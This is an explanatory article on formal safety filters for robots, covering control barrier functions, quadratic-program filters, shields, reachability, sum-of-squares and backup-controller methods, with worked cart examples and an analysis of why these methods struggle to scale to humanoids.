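# Formal safety filters for high-dimensional robot control

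## What a safety filter does

A safety filter is a component between a robot's controller and its motors. Many times a second, the controller proposes a command, such as a torque for each joint. The filter checks the command against a stated safety constraint, like keeping the hand off the table or keeping the feet from crossing. If the command would lead to a violation, the filter replaces it with a nearby one that would not; otherwise, it passes the command through unchanged.

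Engineers usually add a safety filter because they can prove little about the controller. On current humanoid robots the controller, or nominal policy, is often a neural network trained in simulation by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Such a network may follow a human dancer's movements closely and still make the robot's arms collide. In *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*, Morton, Mohnot and Pavone (2026) gave a network controlling a simulated robot an arm-crossing motion to copy, and the arms collided immediately. Correcting the motion beforehand was not enough, because the network's tracking errors could still bring the arms into contact.

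Filters are older than learned controllers. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes one that the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 jets in 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn, the jet went into a dive, and the system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Filters appeal to engineers because they can verify the filter once and then change the controller as often as they like. It is less clear whether a filter with a mathematical guarantee can also protect a robot with dozens of joints, and researchers disagree about how to build one that does.

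### Safe now, and able to stay safe

Control engineers usually write the robot as

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x is the state, a list of numbers that normally holds the robot's positions and velocities, and u is the command. f(x) describes how the state drifts when the command is zero, because gravity pulls on the robot and moving limbs keep moving. g(x) describes how strongly each command affects each part of the state. Motors have limits, so u must come from a set of allowed commands.

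A safety function h(x) expresses the constraint as a number that is positive when the constraint holds and negative when the robot has broken it. For a hand near a table, h could be the distance between them. The safe set contains every state in which the constraint holds now.

A small example shows the problem with the safe set. A cart moves on a straight track with a wall at position 1, in metres. The state is the position p and the speed v, and the command is an acceleration u between −1 and 1. The constraint is p ≤ 1, and the obvious safety function is the distance to the wall, 1 − p. Suppose the cart is at p = 0.5, moving towards the wall at v = 0.8, and the controller proposes full acceleration. If the cart keeps accelerating, it hits the wall after 0.48 seconds, but it becomes unable to stop in time much earlier. Stopping from speed v under full braking takes a distance of v²/2. After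 only 0.11 seconds, the cart is at 0.59 with a speed of 0.91, and it needs all of the remaining 0.41 metres to stop. It is still in the safe set at that point, but any further acceleration makes a crash unavoidable.

At v = 1.2, the cart needs 0.72 metres to stop but has only 0.5, so no command can prevent a collision. Even with full braking, it hits the wall at about 0.66 metres per second.

The filter therefore has to keep the robot within a smaller set of states. A control-invariant set is a set of states from which some allowed command keeps the robot safe for all future time. For the cart, the largest such set contains the states with p + v²/2 ≤ 1 when the cart is moving towards the wall, and all states with p ≤ 1 when it is not. Hobbs and colleagues work through the same system with the wall at zero, and give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has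 not crashed yet but cannot stop in time. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this gap between present and future safety as fundamental to safety-critical control. The largest control-invariant set is easy to compute for a cart, but methods for computing it scale badly with the number of state variables.

Terminology varies between papers. Hobbs and colleagues use "safe set" only for a set that the robot can be guaranteed never to leave, and "constraint set" for the states that currently break no rule. *Safety-critical control for autonomous systems* (Cohen, Molnar and Ames, 2024) uses the terms in the same way.

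### The barrier condition

Suppose an engineer has a control-invariant set and a function h that is positive inside the set and zero on its boundary. The filter chooses only one command at a time, but it must keep the state inside the set forever.

The mathematician Mitio Nagumo gave the basic answer in the 1940s. The state cannot leave if h never decreases at the edge, that is, if dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. (The slope of h must not vanish there.) This is correct but awkward to use, since it restricts the command only at the edge itself, which has no thickness. Requiring dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere would be far too strict. For the cart, the function that matches the control-invariant set is

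h = 1 − p − v²/2 (for v above 0)

and its rate of change is −v − vu, or −v(1 + u). With u between −1 and 1 this is never positive, and it reaches zero only under full braking. A cart under the strict rule would have to brake as hard as it could whenever it moved towards the wall, even from a kilometre away.

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, adopted a condition between the two:

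dh/dt ≥ −αh

The gain α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. (The general version replaces αh with any steadily increasing function of h that is zero at zero.) Far from the edge, h is large and the condition lets it fall quickly. The permitted rate of fall shrinks with h, and at the edge the condition is Nagumo's again. With a constant gain, h falls no faster than an exponential, so h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), and an h that starts positive stays positive. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) stress in *Control Barrier Functions* that the condition is also useful if noise pushes the state slightly outside the set. There h is negative, so the right-hand side is positive, and any command that meets the condition brings the state back.

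A function h for which some command can always meet this condition is called a control barrier function (CBF), or barrier function for short. The distance to the wall, 1 − p, does not qualify because its rate of change, −v, does not contain the command u, so no command can change that rate at that instant. Engineers say the distance has relative degree two because they must differentiate it twice before u appears. Subtracting v²/2 makes h depend on speed, so u appears in its first derivative. Robots generally have this problem because motors act on acceleration, while most constraints concern position.

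### The quadratic program

The chain rule splits the rate of change of h into a part that the command cannot affect and a part that it can:

dh/dt = A(x) + B(x)u, where A = ∇h·f and B = ∇h·g

A is a single number and B is a row with one entry per command. When the filter runs, it has a measurement of the state, so A, B and h are known and the barrier condition A + Bu ≥ −αh is a linear inequality in u. The acceptable commands lie on one side of a plane in the space of commands.

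Writing u₀ for the command that the controller proposed, the filter solves

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to A + Bu ≥ −αh, with u allowed

Minimizing a squared distance under linear constraints is a quadratic program (QP), which standard software solves quickly. A filter that works this way is called a QP filter. The constraints are linear because the robot model is linear in the command. If the command entered the dynamics nonlinearly, the constraint would be nonlinear too, and the problem would generally no longer be a QP.

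With a single barrier constraint, and leaving motor limits aside, the filter needs no solver. Compute the margin m = A + Bu₀ + αh. If m is zero or more, the proposed command already satisfies the condition and u = u₀. If m is negative, the closest acceptable command lies on the plane, straight across from u₀:

u = u₀ − (m/‖B‖²)Bᵀ

As Cohen and colleagues point out, this makes the filter cheap enough for very modest hardware.

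For the earlier cart at p = 0.5 and v = 0.8, with gain 1 and a proposed acceleration of +1, the barrier function is h = 1 − 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18. A and B both equal −v = −0.8. The margin is −0.8 − 0.8 + 0.18 = −1.42, so the filter has to act. The correction is (−1.42/0.64) × (−0.8) = 1.775, and the new command is 1 − 1.775 = −0.775. The filter has replaced full acceleration with fairly hard braking. At v = 1.2, the same calculation gives h = −0.22 and a required acceleration of about −1.18, which is beyond the motor limits. The quadratic program then has no solution, which is the correct result because the cart can no longer stop in time.

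The gain strongly affects how early the filter steps in. With a gain of 10 instead of 1, the margin at p = 0.5 becomes +0.2, so the filter lets the full acceleration through. Both settings keep the cart off the wall in theory. For a cart moving at 0.8 under full acceleration, a gain of 1 triggers the first correction almost two metres from the wall, while a gain of 10 triggers it just under half a metre away. The low gain reduces task performance by forbidding safe behaviour, a loss that engineers call conservatism. The high gain makes the correction late and abrupt, with little room for error.

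### Shields

Computer scientists developed a similar device, called a shield, from a different starting point. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts with a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "the tank never runs dry". It adds an abstraction of the environment, a coarse model with finitely many states that has to cover everything the real environment might do. The specification and the abstraction together define a game. At each turn the environment picks any event that the abstraction permits and the learning agent picks an action, and the agent loses if the specification is ever broken. Solving the game gives the winning region, which is the set of all states from which the agent can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows only actions that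 are sure to lead to another state in this region. It can give the agent a list of permitted actions before the agent chooses, or replace a bad choice afterward.

One worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in one or two litres a second, up to one litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The game for this tank has 602 states. The resulting shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because an open valve can add six litres before it can close.

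Like the v²/2 term for the cart, the 93-litre limit leaves room to stop. The winning region is the finite-state counterpart of a control-invariant set. Neither shields nor QP filters depend on how the controller works, and both leave its commands unchanged where they can. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then cause a violation. The QP filter is minimal in a weaker sense. It finds the command nearest to the controller's that satisfies a particular barrier condition with a particular gain, and with a gain of 1 it prevents the cart from taking some safe actions.

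Shields can also enforce rules about timing, like the three-second rule for the valve, which a barrier function of the tank's level alone cannot express. But a shield needs a finite list of states. A designer can make one for a water tank by counting the water in whole litres, but a robot has no such natural list because its joint angles and velocities vary continuously.

### Three meanings of "high-dimensional"

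In a paper about a robot's safety filter, "high-dimensional" may mean that the robot has many state variables, that the filter adjusts many commands, or that it enforces many constraints. In practice, one of these can be true without the others, as in the case of a humanoid.

The Unitree G1, used in several recent experiments, is about 1.32 metres tall and weighs 35 kilograms. It has 29 joints: 12 in the legs, 3 in the waist and 7 in each arm, according to *Traceable Human-to-Humanoid Sign Language Benchmarking* (2026). Describing its pose takes 35 numbers: 29 joint angles and six for the body's position and orientation in the room. Each has a matching velocity, so the state has about 70 numbers. There are only 29 commands, one torque per joint, because no motor acts directly on the body's position or orientation.

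The number of constraints depends on what the designer cares about. Morton and colleagues write an upper and a lower limit for every joint, which makes 58 inequalities for 29 joints. They add one for each edge of the area spanned by the feet, within which the robot's centre of mass should stay, and one for each pair of bodies that might collide. In simulations in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a humanoid following a hand trajectory pushed its left hand more than five centimetres into its own torso without a filter, but the hand and torso stayed apart with one.

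A high-dimensional state causes difficulty mostly before the robot runs, when someone has to find a valid barrier function. At run time, the quadratic program needs only the values of A, B and h at the current state and does not search over other states.

The number of commands determines the number of unknowns in the quadratic program, and 29 unknowns is not many. Morton and colleagues run their filters on the robot's full body more than 1,000 times a second.

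Adding constraints to the program makes it more likely that no command satisfies all of them. The simple formula for a single constraint also no longer applies. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) extends that formula to any number of constraints, but it takes a different form for each combination of constraints that bind at the solution, and ten constraints have 1,024 combinations. A solver finds the right combination without trying them all, but an aircraft maker would have to certify the solver for every flight condition, and solving a quadratic program at every step slows down reinforcement learning that runs many simulations in parallel.

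A robot's joint count alone can therefore mislead. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes tests on a real G1 with 29 joints. The robot's state is high-dimensional, but the filter corrects low-dimensional, high-level walking commands, which the robot's onboard controller turns into joint movements.

### What the guarantee requires

According to the theorem behind the QP filter, a robot that starts inside the control-invariant set and satisfies the barrier condition at every moment will never break the constraint, however bad its controller is. People who build these filters for humanoids tend to be careful about claiming this guarantee. Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026) use a filter of this type in *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, and they measure how often the robot violates its constraints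 instead of claiming an unconditional guarantee. The guarantee depends on five conditions.

1. The barrier function is valid. Every state with h ≥ 0 must lie in the safe set, and the command must be able to keep h from falling too fast. For the cart, 1 − p − v²/2 passes this test and 1 − p fails it.

2. An allowed command always satisfies the barrier condition. The cart meets this one, because full braking holds h constant and is available from every state. With several constraints, a single command has to satisfy all of them at once. Humanoid filters often include slack, which lets the solver break a constraint at a penalty when no command fits, and Morton and colleagues accordingly call the resulting guarantee soft.

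3. The model is correct. The filter computes A and B from f and g, so a wrong mass or an unexpected foot contact gives it the wrong inequality to enforce.

4. Sampling is fast enough. The proof treats time as continuous, while a real filter holds each command until its next update. With a gain of 10 and an update every 0.2 seconds, the full acceleration that the filter allowed at p = 0.5 would carry the cart to p = 0.68 at a speed of 1, too fast to stop.

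5. The state estimates are accurate. A cart at p = 0.7 moving at 0.8 cannot stop in time, and if its sensors put it at 0.5, the filter computes a comfortable h of 0.18.

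## Why earlier formal methods stopped at small systems

The hard part of building a QP filter is finding a barrier function and proving it is valid. Solving the quadratic program afterwards takes little computation.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that the cost of a quadratic program grows only polynomially. The proof, by contrast, has to cover every state at once:

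for every state x with h(x) ≥ 0, some allowed u satisfies A(x) + B(x)u ≥ −αh(x)

Testing a sample of states does not show that a barrier function works in every state. Suppose an engineer records only whether each of a humanoid's 70 or so state variables lies in the upper or lower half of its range. There are 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹, possible combinations. A simulator that checked a billion states per second would need around 37,000 years to try one state from each combination, and the barrier function could still fail at another state in the same combination. A proof has to cover all of these states without checking them one by one.

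Most classical methods try to describe the control-invariant set explicitly, whereas newer filters use a backup controller to define it implicitly. How fast the computation grows with the system's dimension depends on how each classical method describes the set.

### Reachability on a grid

The most direct approach, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, computes a safety value V(s) for every state s. V(s) is the lowest value h will reach from s onward under the best possible control. If V(s) is zero or more, some sequence of commands keeps h from ever going negative. The states with V ≥ 0 therefore form the largest control-invariant set inside the safe set. The name comes from the type of equation that V satisfies in continuous time.

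In discrete time, write f(s,a) for the state that follows s when the controller takes action a. Then

V(s) = min{h(s), max over a of V(f(s,a))}

The worst value from now on is the lower of the current h and the worst value from the next state on. The equation takes a maximum over actions because the controller picks the action with the best future. To solve the equation, the computer starts with V = h everywhere, applies the right-hand side to every state, and repeats until the values stop changing.

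For the cart from the previous section, h = 1 − p is the distance to the wall, and the time step is 0.1 seconds. At p = 0.5 and v = 0.8, the first guess for V is 0.5. Full braking takes the cart to 0.575 one step later, so the first sweep lowers the value to 0.425. The next two sweeps give 0.36 and 0.305, and after eight sweeps the value settles at 0.18, because the cart can stop 0.18 metres from the wall. The barrier function 1 − p − v²/2 gave the same number, but this method doesn't require the formula for stopping distance. From the same position at v = 1.2, the value settles at −0.22, which is negative because the cart can't stop before the wall.

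According to Krasowski and colleagues, the method handles safe sets of any shape and bounded disturbances, such as wind, even when they push the system in the worst possible direction. But the computer has to store V for every state, normally on a grid, and the number of grid points multiplies with each new state variable.

A grid with 101 points per axis has about a million cells for three state variables and about 100 million for four. At four bytes per cell, the four-variable table takes roughly 400 megabytes, which is easy to store. Six variables need about 4 terabytes. Ten need about 10²⁰ cells, or more than 400 million terabytes, and the computer has to sweep through every cell repeatedly.

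A coarser grid with 11 points per axis shrinks the table for ten variables to about 100 gigabytes, but each cell is then ten times as wide, which makes the edge of the set correspondingly less precise. Coarsening the grid is not enough for a humanoid, whose 70 variables give 10²¹ cells even with two points per axis.

Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at four state variables, citing a 2018 review by Mo Chen and Claire Tomlin. Engineers can handle larger systems if the parts barely affect each other, by solving each part on its own small grid. A humanoid does not split this way, because swinging an arm also moves the torso and changes the load on the feet. Researchers have also trained neural networks to approximate V without a grid, but these approximations do not come with a proof.

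### Sum-of-squares certificates

Sum-of-squares programming replaces the table with a formula. The engineer assumes that h is a polynomial in the state variables and uses a solver to find its coefficients. The barrier condition then requires that a certain polynomial is never negative.

Checking such a claim is hard in general, but there is a convenient sufficient test. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares cannot be negative. For example,

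x² − 2xy + 2y² = (x − y)² + y²

The certificate for this is a symmetric matrix Q. The polynomial equals zᵀQz, where the vector z lists the products of variables up to half the polynomial's degree. In the example, z is (x, y) and Q has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). If Q is positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀQv is nonnegative for every vector v, the polynomial is a sum of squares. Searching for such a matrix is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem that solvers handle well when Q is small.

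For a polynomial of degree 6 in n variables, z contains every product of up to three variables, where a variable may repeat. Its length is (n+1)(n+2)(n+3)/6, and Q has that many rows and columns.

| State variables | Grid cells, 101 points per axis | Side of Q, degree 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,201 | 10 |
| 4 | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 35 |
| 6 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 84 |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 286 |
| 70 | 2 × 10¹⁴⁰ | 62,196 |

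The side of the matrix Q grows roughly with the cube of the number of variables, much more slowly than the grid does. Ten state variables are manageable, but with 70, Q has about 1.9 billion independent entries. The solver also has to match the polynomial's coefficients one by one, which takes 8,008 equations for ten variables and about 219 million for 70.

Degree 6 may be too low even for small systems. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark with only two state variables for which, according to earlier work, this kind of method finds no barrier function below degree 6. The solver also has to certify the rate of change of h, which usually has a higher degree than h. If h has degree 6 and the dynamics have degree 2, dh/dt has degree 7. A sum of squares always has even degree,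 so the certificate needs degree 8. For 70 variables, this raises the side of Q to about 1.15 million.

Robots pose two further problems for sum-of-squares methods. First, these methods generally require polynomial dynamics, but a robot's joint angles enter its equations through sines and cosines. Computing its accelerations also means inverting a mass matrix, which produces ratios of such terms. Engineers can approximate these functions with polynomials, but then they have to bound the approximation error. Second, if the solver has to find a controller together with h, the unknown coefficients of one multiply those of the other, so the problem is no longer convex. Engineers usually hold one fixed while they solve for the other, which does not guarantee the best answer.

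### Shields over a finite abstraction

The water-tank shield of Alshiekh and colleagues needed a finite list of states. An engineer can try to make such a list for a robot by dividing its state space into boxes. For each box and action, the engineer computes every box that the robot could reach in one step from any state in the starting box. These boxes and transitions form a finite abstraction, on which a computer can solve the safety game.

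The boxes also introduce errors, as the cart example shows. Suppose each box is 0.1 wide in both position and speed, and each time step is 0.1 seconds. The cart is in the box with p between 0.4 and 0.5 and v between 0.8 and 0.9. Under full braking, a cart starting anywhere in this box stops at or before p = 0.905, short of the wall.

In the abstraction, the cart may be as far along as 0.585 after one step, which lies in the box from 0.5 to 0.6. The abstraction records only the box, so the cart must be treated as if it could be at 0.6. After the next step this limit rises to 0.7, then 0.8, and so on. On the sixth step the modelled cart goes through the wall at 1.035. The shield therefore has to reject the starting box, even though every real cart in it could stop with almost ten centimetres to spare.

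Smaller boxes reduce this conservatism, but more of them are needed. Ten boxes per axis already give 10⁷⁰ boxes for a humanoid. The number of possible actions also grows with the number of motors. Even if each of 29 motors could only push forwards, push backwards or do nothing, every box would require examining about 7 × 10¹³ combined actions. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that shields built from temporal logic in this way suit only small discrete state spaces.

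### Symbolic shields: REVEL and SPICE

Symbolic methods describe whole regions with formulas, such as sets of linear inequalities, instead of listing boxes. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) introduced REVEL, a symbolic system for reinforcement learning that must stay safe during training.

REVEL combines a neural network with a simpler controller, the shield, and a set of states φ from which the shield is provably safe. At each step, it uses a worst-case model to compute every state the network's action could lead to. If all of them lie in φ, the robot takes the network's action; otherwise, it takes the shield's.

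This arrangement means REVEL never has to verify the network, which mattered because the best verification tools of the time could not verify any of the networks from these experiments within half an hour. The shield is much easier to verify because it consists of a few linear controllers, each responsible for one region of the state space. The verifier starts with a simple shape that contains all possible starting states and pushes it through the model step by step, always rounding outwards. If the shape never touches an unsafe state, the robot cannot reach one. REVEL also rebuilds the shield five times during training to imitate the improving network, so that the shield interferes less.

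The ten test tasks include swinging up a pendulum, following another car, driving under a speed limit and steering a robot around an obstacle. Several involve movement on a plane, which takes four state variables (two positions and two velocities). Two standard learning algorithms without a worst-case guarantee broke the safety rules in eight of the ten tasks, although one of the algorithms was designed with safety constraints in mind.

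Even for systems this small, the proofs could be slow. Building the shields over a training run took 56 seconds for the car-following task but about seven hours for a car driving on a plane with noise. The guarantee also covers a fixed number of time steps rather than all future time.

REVEL depends on a hand-written model of each task. The model replaces curved functions such as sines with straight-line upper and lower bounds, so that it includes everything the real system could do. For a humanoid, such a model would have to include each way the feet can touch, slip on or leave the ground. The shield would also grow, because a linear controller has one coefficient for each pairing of a state variable with a command. That makes eight coefficients for a robot that accelerates along two axes of a plane, and 2,030 for a humanoid with 70 state variables and 29 motors. The verifier has to prove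 safety over a range of values for all these coefficients at once.

SPICE replaces the handwritten model with one it learns from data during training. Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022) tested it on the same ten tasks in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*. At every step, SPICE approximates the learned model near the current state with a linear model plus an error bound. It then works backwards from the safety constraint to find the weakest precondition, which is the condition a sequence of actions must meet to keep the system safe for the next few steps.

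In one example, a car drives at 0.9 with a speed limit of 1. An acceleration a changes its speed by 0.1a per step, and noise can add up to 0.01. Looking two steps ahead, SPICE obtains two inequalities for the next two accelerations:

0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1 and 0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1

If the learning agent proposes a₀ = 1, the car might exceed the limit. The inequalities allow at most a₀ = 0.9, and only if the car can then brake slightly, with a₁ at or below −0.1. A quadratic program finds the acceptable action closest to the proposed one. When the safe region consists of several convex pieces, SPICE solves one quadratic program per piece.

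SPICE does not compute a control-invariant set, so it needs no grid or search over all states, and its computation grows much more slowly with the number of state variables. However, it looked only five steps ahead in the experiments, and a state can be safe for five steps even when a later violation is unavoidable. For example, a fast cart may be unable to stop before a wall that it won't reach within five steps. The guarantee is also statistical. If the learned model has a 1% chance of exceeding its error bound at each step, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for five steps is about 95%.

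On average, SPICE had 89% fewer safety violations during training than constrained policy optimization, a standard learning algorithm with safety constraints, and 73% fewer than a filter based on a neural safety predictor. In the mountain-car task, where a weak car rocks back and forth to climb a hill, SPICE had 6 violations, while each alternative had more than 2,000. But it still had 1,861 in one of the obstacle tasks and 1,211 in the pendulum task, and the neural filter had fewer violations than SPICE in three tasks.

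Planning further ahead did not reliably make SPICE safer. In several tasks, longer horizons led to more violations because the model's errors accumulated until no sequence of actions satisfied the inequalities. SPICE then fell back on a simple controller that could not always keep the system safe. A longer horizon therefore cannot make up for the lack of an invariant set when a method plans through an approximate model.

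### What researchers usually tested

The tasks in these experiments were typical of the field. Krasowski and colleagues searched two databases for work on reinforcement learning with hard safety guarantees and found 47 qualifying papers among 620 results. The general-purpose methods in their survey mostly ran on pendulums, carts with poles, cruise control, grid worlds and quadrotors. They found few works on high-dimensional nonlinear systems. One exception was a cooperative manipulation task that used a barrier function derived from a temporal-logic formula.

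Their own benchmark uses a pendulum with two state variables and a quadrotor confined to a vertical plane, with six state variables and two commands. They computed a control-invariant set for each system in advance, using linearized dynamics for the quadrotor, and then compared ways of correcting unsafe actions across five learning algorithms. With these sets available, every corrected agent stayed safe throughout training, as expected from the theory. The uncorrected agents still violated the constraints after their performance had stopped improving.

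The benchmark also shows that a method can scale in one step but not in the next. The algorithm that computed the invariant sets can handle high-dimensional nonlinear systems. It describes each set compactly as a zonotope, a shape formed by summing line segments. To check an action, however, the researchers needed the zonotope's flat faces as inequalities, and they found that this conversion took too much computation for larger systems because the number of faces grows so quickly. With two segments per state variable, a zonotope can have up to 1,584 faces in six dimensions and about 2 × 10⁴¹ in 70.

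Krasowski and colleagues used small test systems but expect their results to carry over to real machines, because engineers often replace a complicated machine with a simpler model and an error term. This is reasonable, but someone then has to prove that the model and error term together cover everything the full machine does.

### Proving a trained barrier function

A neural network can represent complicated sets without using a grid or being limited to polynomials. To train one as a barrier function, engineers sample many states and penalize the network wherever it gives an unsafe state a positive value or violates the barrier condition. Training does not prove anything about the states between the samples, so a separate program has to check the trained network.

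Many such networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off). The network divides the state space into regions within which no unit switches on or off. In each region, the network's output is a linear function, w·x + b, where w and b depend on the region.

Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, use this structure to obtain an exact test. Nagumo's condition applies only at the edge of the set, where the network's output is zero. In a linear region, the output changes at the rate w·f(x), so the set is invariant exactly when w·f(x) ≥ 0 at every edge point of every region that the edge properly crosses. Their program picks one safe and one unsafe point and repeatedly halves the line between them until it finds such a region. It then moves through neighbouring regions until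 it has covered the whole edge. In each region, it either solves an optimization problem or uses dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas, to search for a state that violates the condition. If dReal finds none, the condition holds in that region.

Seven of the 24 networks tested were not valid barrier functions, which is a good reason to check a trained barrier function before trusting it. An earlier exact method, from 2023, could verify networks only for the two-variable system. On the systems with three, four and six variables, it either returned no result or ran out of memory.

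The newer test handled all of them, but its running time rose steeply with the number of state variables. For a network with one layer of 32 units, the check took 23 times as long on a linear system with four state variables as on a nonlinear one with two. On the six-variable system, a network of only 20 units took about 5,000 times as long as the 32-unit network had with two variables. The systems differ in more than their size, so these ratios do not give an exact growth law. The time rises because the edge of the set is a curve when there are two state variables but a five-dimensional surface when there are six, and the surface crosses many more regions. Larger networks also take longer to check. In the four-variable system, going from 16 units to 48 multiplied the time by about 1,000.

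The systems in these tests also have no command input, so the check shows only that a set is invariant under fixed dynamics. A filter requires proof that, at every state in the set, some allowed command keeps the system inside it.

Vertovec and colleagues include the command and allow smooth networks as well as ReLU ones. They give up exactness for speed. Their program divides the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. Inside each simplex, it uses linear bound propagation to compute linear upper and lower bounds for the network, its slope and the robot's dynamics, then combines these into a linear lower bound on the barrier condition. A linear function on a simplex is smallest at a corner, so checking the corners covers every state inside. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the condition holds, the program splits the simplex along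 its longest edge and tries again.

The new method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds on two networks, each with two layers of 64 units, while dReal took about 11 and 30 minutes. On two other networks, one with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, the new method took 25 and 145 seconds, while dReal timed out. All tests ran on an ordinary desktop computer with an older graphics card.

These gains are large, but they are mainly in the size of the network. The test systems have between two and four state variables. The slowest proof took 36 minutes and examined about three million regions, for a network with just two layers of 64 units. Splitting remains the bottleneck, because halving a region along every axis produces four pieces for two state variables, 16 for four, and about 10²¹ for 70. Good bounds let the program leave large regions whole, but it still needs many small ones near the edge of the set,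 where the barrier condition has little slack.

### Verifying a learned filter

A filter based on a barrier function still needs a robot model at run time, because its quadratic program uses A and B. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) verified a filter that needs no such model at run time in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*. They trained a network Q(x,u) to estimate the safety value of taking command u in state x and acting as well as possible afterwards. With the sign convention used here, the filter accepts a command when Q(x,u) ≥ 0.

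For the filter to be safe, the network must satisfy two conditions whenever Q(x,u) ≥ 0. The current state x must obey the constraint, and after the robot carries out u, some command u′ must give Q ≥ 0 in the new state. The same argument applies at each step, so the robot always has an acceptable command left.

To prove that u′ exists, the researchers trained a second network to suggest one. If its suggestion always passes, a suitable command always exists. They wrote both conditions as a mixed-integer program, which has an on-or-off variable for each ReLU unit that could be in either state. In the worst case, each such unit doubles the number of combinations to check. The proof also needs a model of the dynamics to predict the new state, though the finished filter does not.

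When the solver found a counterexample, the researchers trained the network further on it. Repeated correction tends to shrink the accepted set towards nothing, because a network that rejects every command satisfies both conditions. With an ordinary network, the verified set had size zero on all four test tasks. The researchers then built a network that computes one list of numbers from the state and another from the state and command together, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and adds up the results. This matches how a command changes the safety value over a short time step, where the command multiplies a quantity that depends on the state. The new network's verified sets had reported sizes between 0.47 and 0.69.

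The smallest of the four tasks was a double integrator, the same kind of system as the cart. The networks had three to six inputs, counting both state and command, and 32 units in each hidden layer. Only one task, steering a wheeled vehicle, had nonlinear dynamics. The robot arm was modeled as linear, although on a real arm with several joints, the torque needed to accelerate one joint depends on the angles and speeds of the others.

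## View one: guarantee safety through a backup controller

A filter does not need an explicit control-invariant set if it can confirm, at each moment, that one known recovery manoeuvre still works from the robot's current state. Hobbs and colleagues consider this a key advantage of the approach, because a computer can check the manoeuvre by simulating one trajectory instead of searching the whole state space.

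The engineer supplies a backup controller and a base set. The backup controller is a fixed controller that carries out the recovery. The base set is a small region of states, and the engineer has proved that the backup controller keeps the robot there once it is inside. For the cart, the backup controller could be full braking, and the base set would contain every state in which the cart has stopped before the wall. For a drone, the base set could be a small region around a steady hover.

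### Scoring a simulated recovery

Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, explain how to build a barrier function from these two parts. From the current state x, the filter simulates the backup controller for T seconds. Write x_s for the predicted state s seconds into the recovery. The barrier function is the lowest safety margin along the way:

h_b(x) = min{h(x_s) for every s from 0 to T, h₀(x_T)}

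Here h is the usual safety function, and h₀ is positive inside the base set. If h_b(x) ≥ 0, the recovery from x satisfies every constraint and ends in the base set.

The states with h_b ≥ 0 form a control-invariant set. If the robot is partway through a successful recovery, it can complete the rest, and the backup controller can then hold it in the base set. Every state along the recovery is therefore also a state from which the robot can recover. This argument holds for any number of state variables, so the engineer only has to prove that the backup controller can hold the robot in the base set.

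The guarantee also holds for a bad backup controller, but the set is smaller. The cart at p = 0.5 and v = 0.8 can stop at 0.82 under full braking. A backup controller that brakes at half force would not stop it until 1.14, past the wall at 1, so the filter would wrongly treat this state as unrecoverable.

### Constraints on the current command

Chen and colleagues filter commands with a quadratic program, which can make smaller and earlier corrections than a filter that waits until h_b reaches zero and then hands control to the backup controller. To use the program, the filter must compute how the current command would change the simulated recovery.

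It gets this from a sensitivity matrix S_s. Each entry gives the change in one predicted state variable, s seconds ahead, per unit change in one current state variable. The matrix starts as the identity, and the computer updates it alongside the simulation:

dS_s/ds = J(x_s)S_s

J contains the derivatives of the robot's motion under the backup controller. If F(x) is the rate of change of the state under that controller, the command u must satisfy, for every s,

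∇h(x_s)·[S_s(f(x) + g(x)u) − F(x_s)] ≥ −αh(x_s)

The first term in the brackets describes how the robot's present motion affects the prediction. The second accounts for the shrinking time between the present and the predicted moment, which is fixed on the clock. Once the simulation finishes, everything except u is known, so the constraint is linear in u. A similar constraint, without the F term, keeps the end of the recovery inside the base set.

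For the cart, the constraint s seconds ahead is −s(1 + u) ≥ −αh(x_s) until the cart stops. With a gain of 1, the predicted margin 0.4 seconds ahead is 0.26 metres, which requires u ≤ −0.35. The predicted margin 0.8 seconds ahead, when the cart comes to rest, is 0.18 metres, which requires u ≤ −0.775. The quadratic program therefore returns −0.775, the same command that the hand-derived barrier function 1 − p − v²/2 gave.

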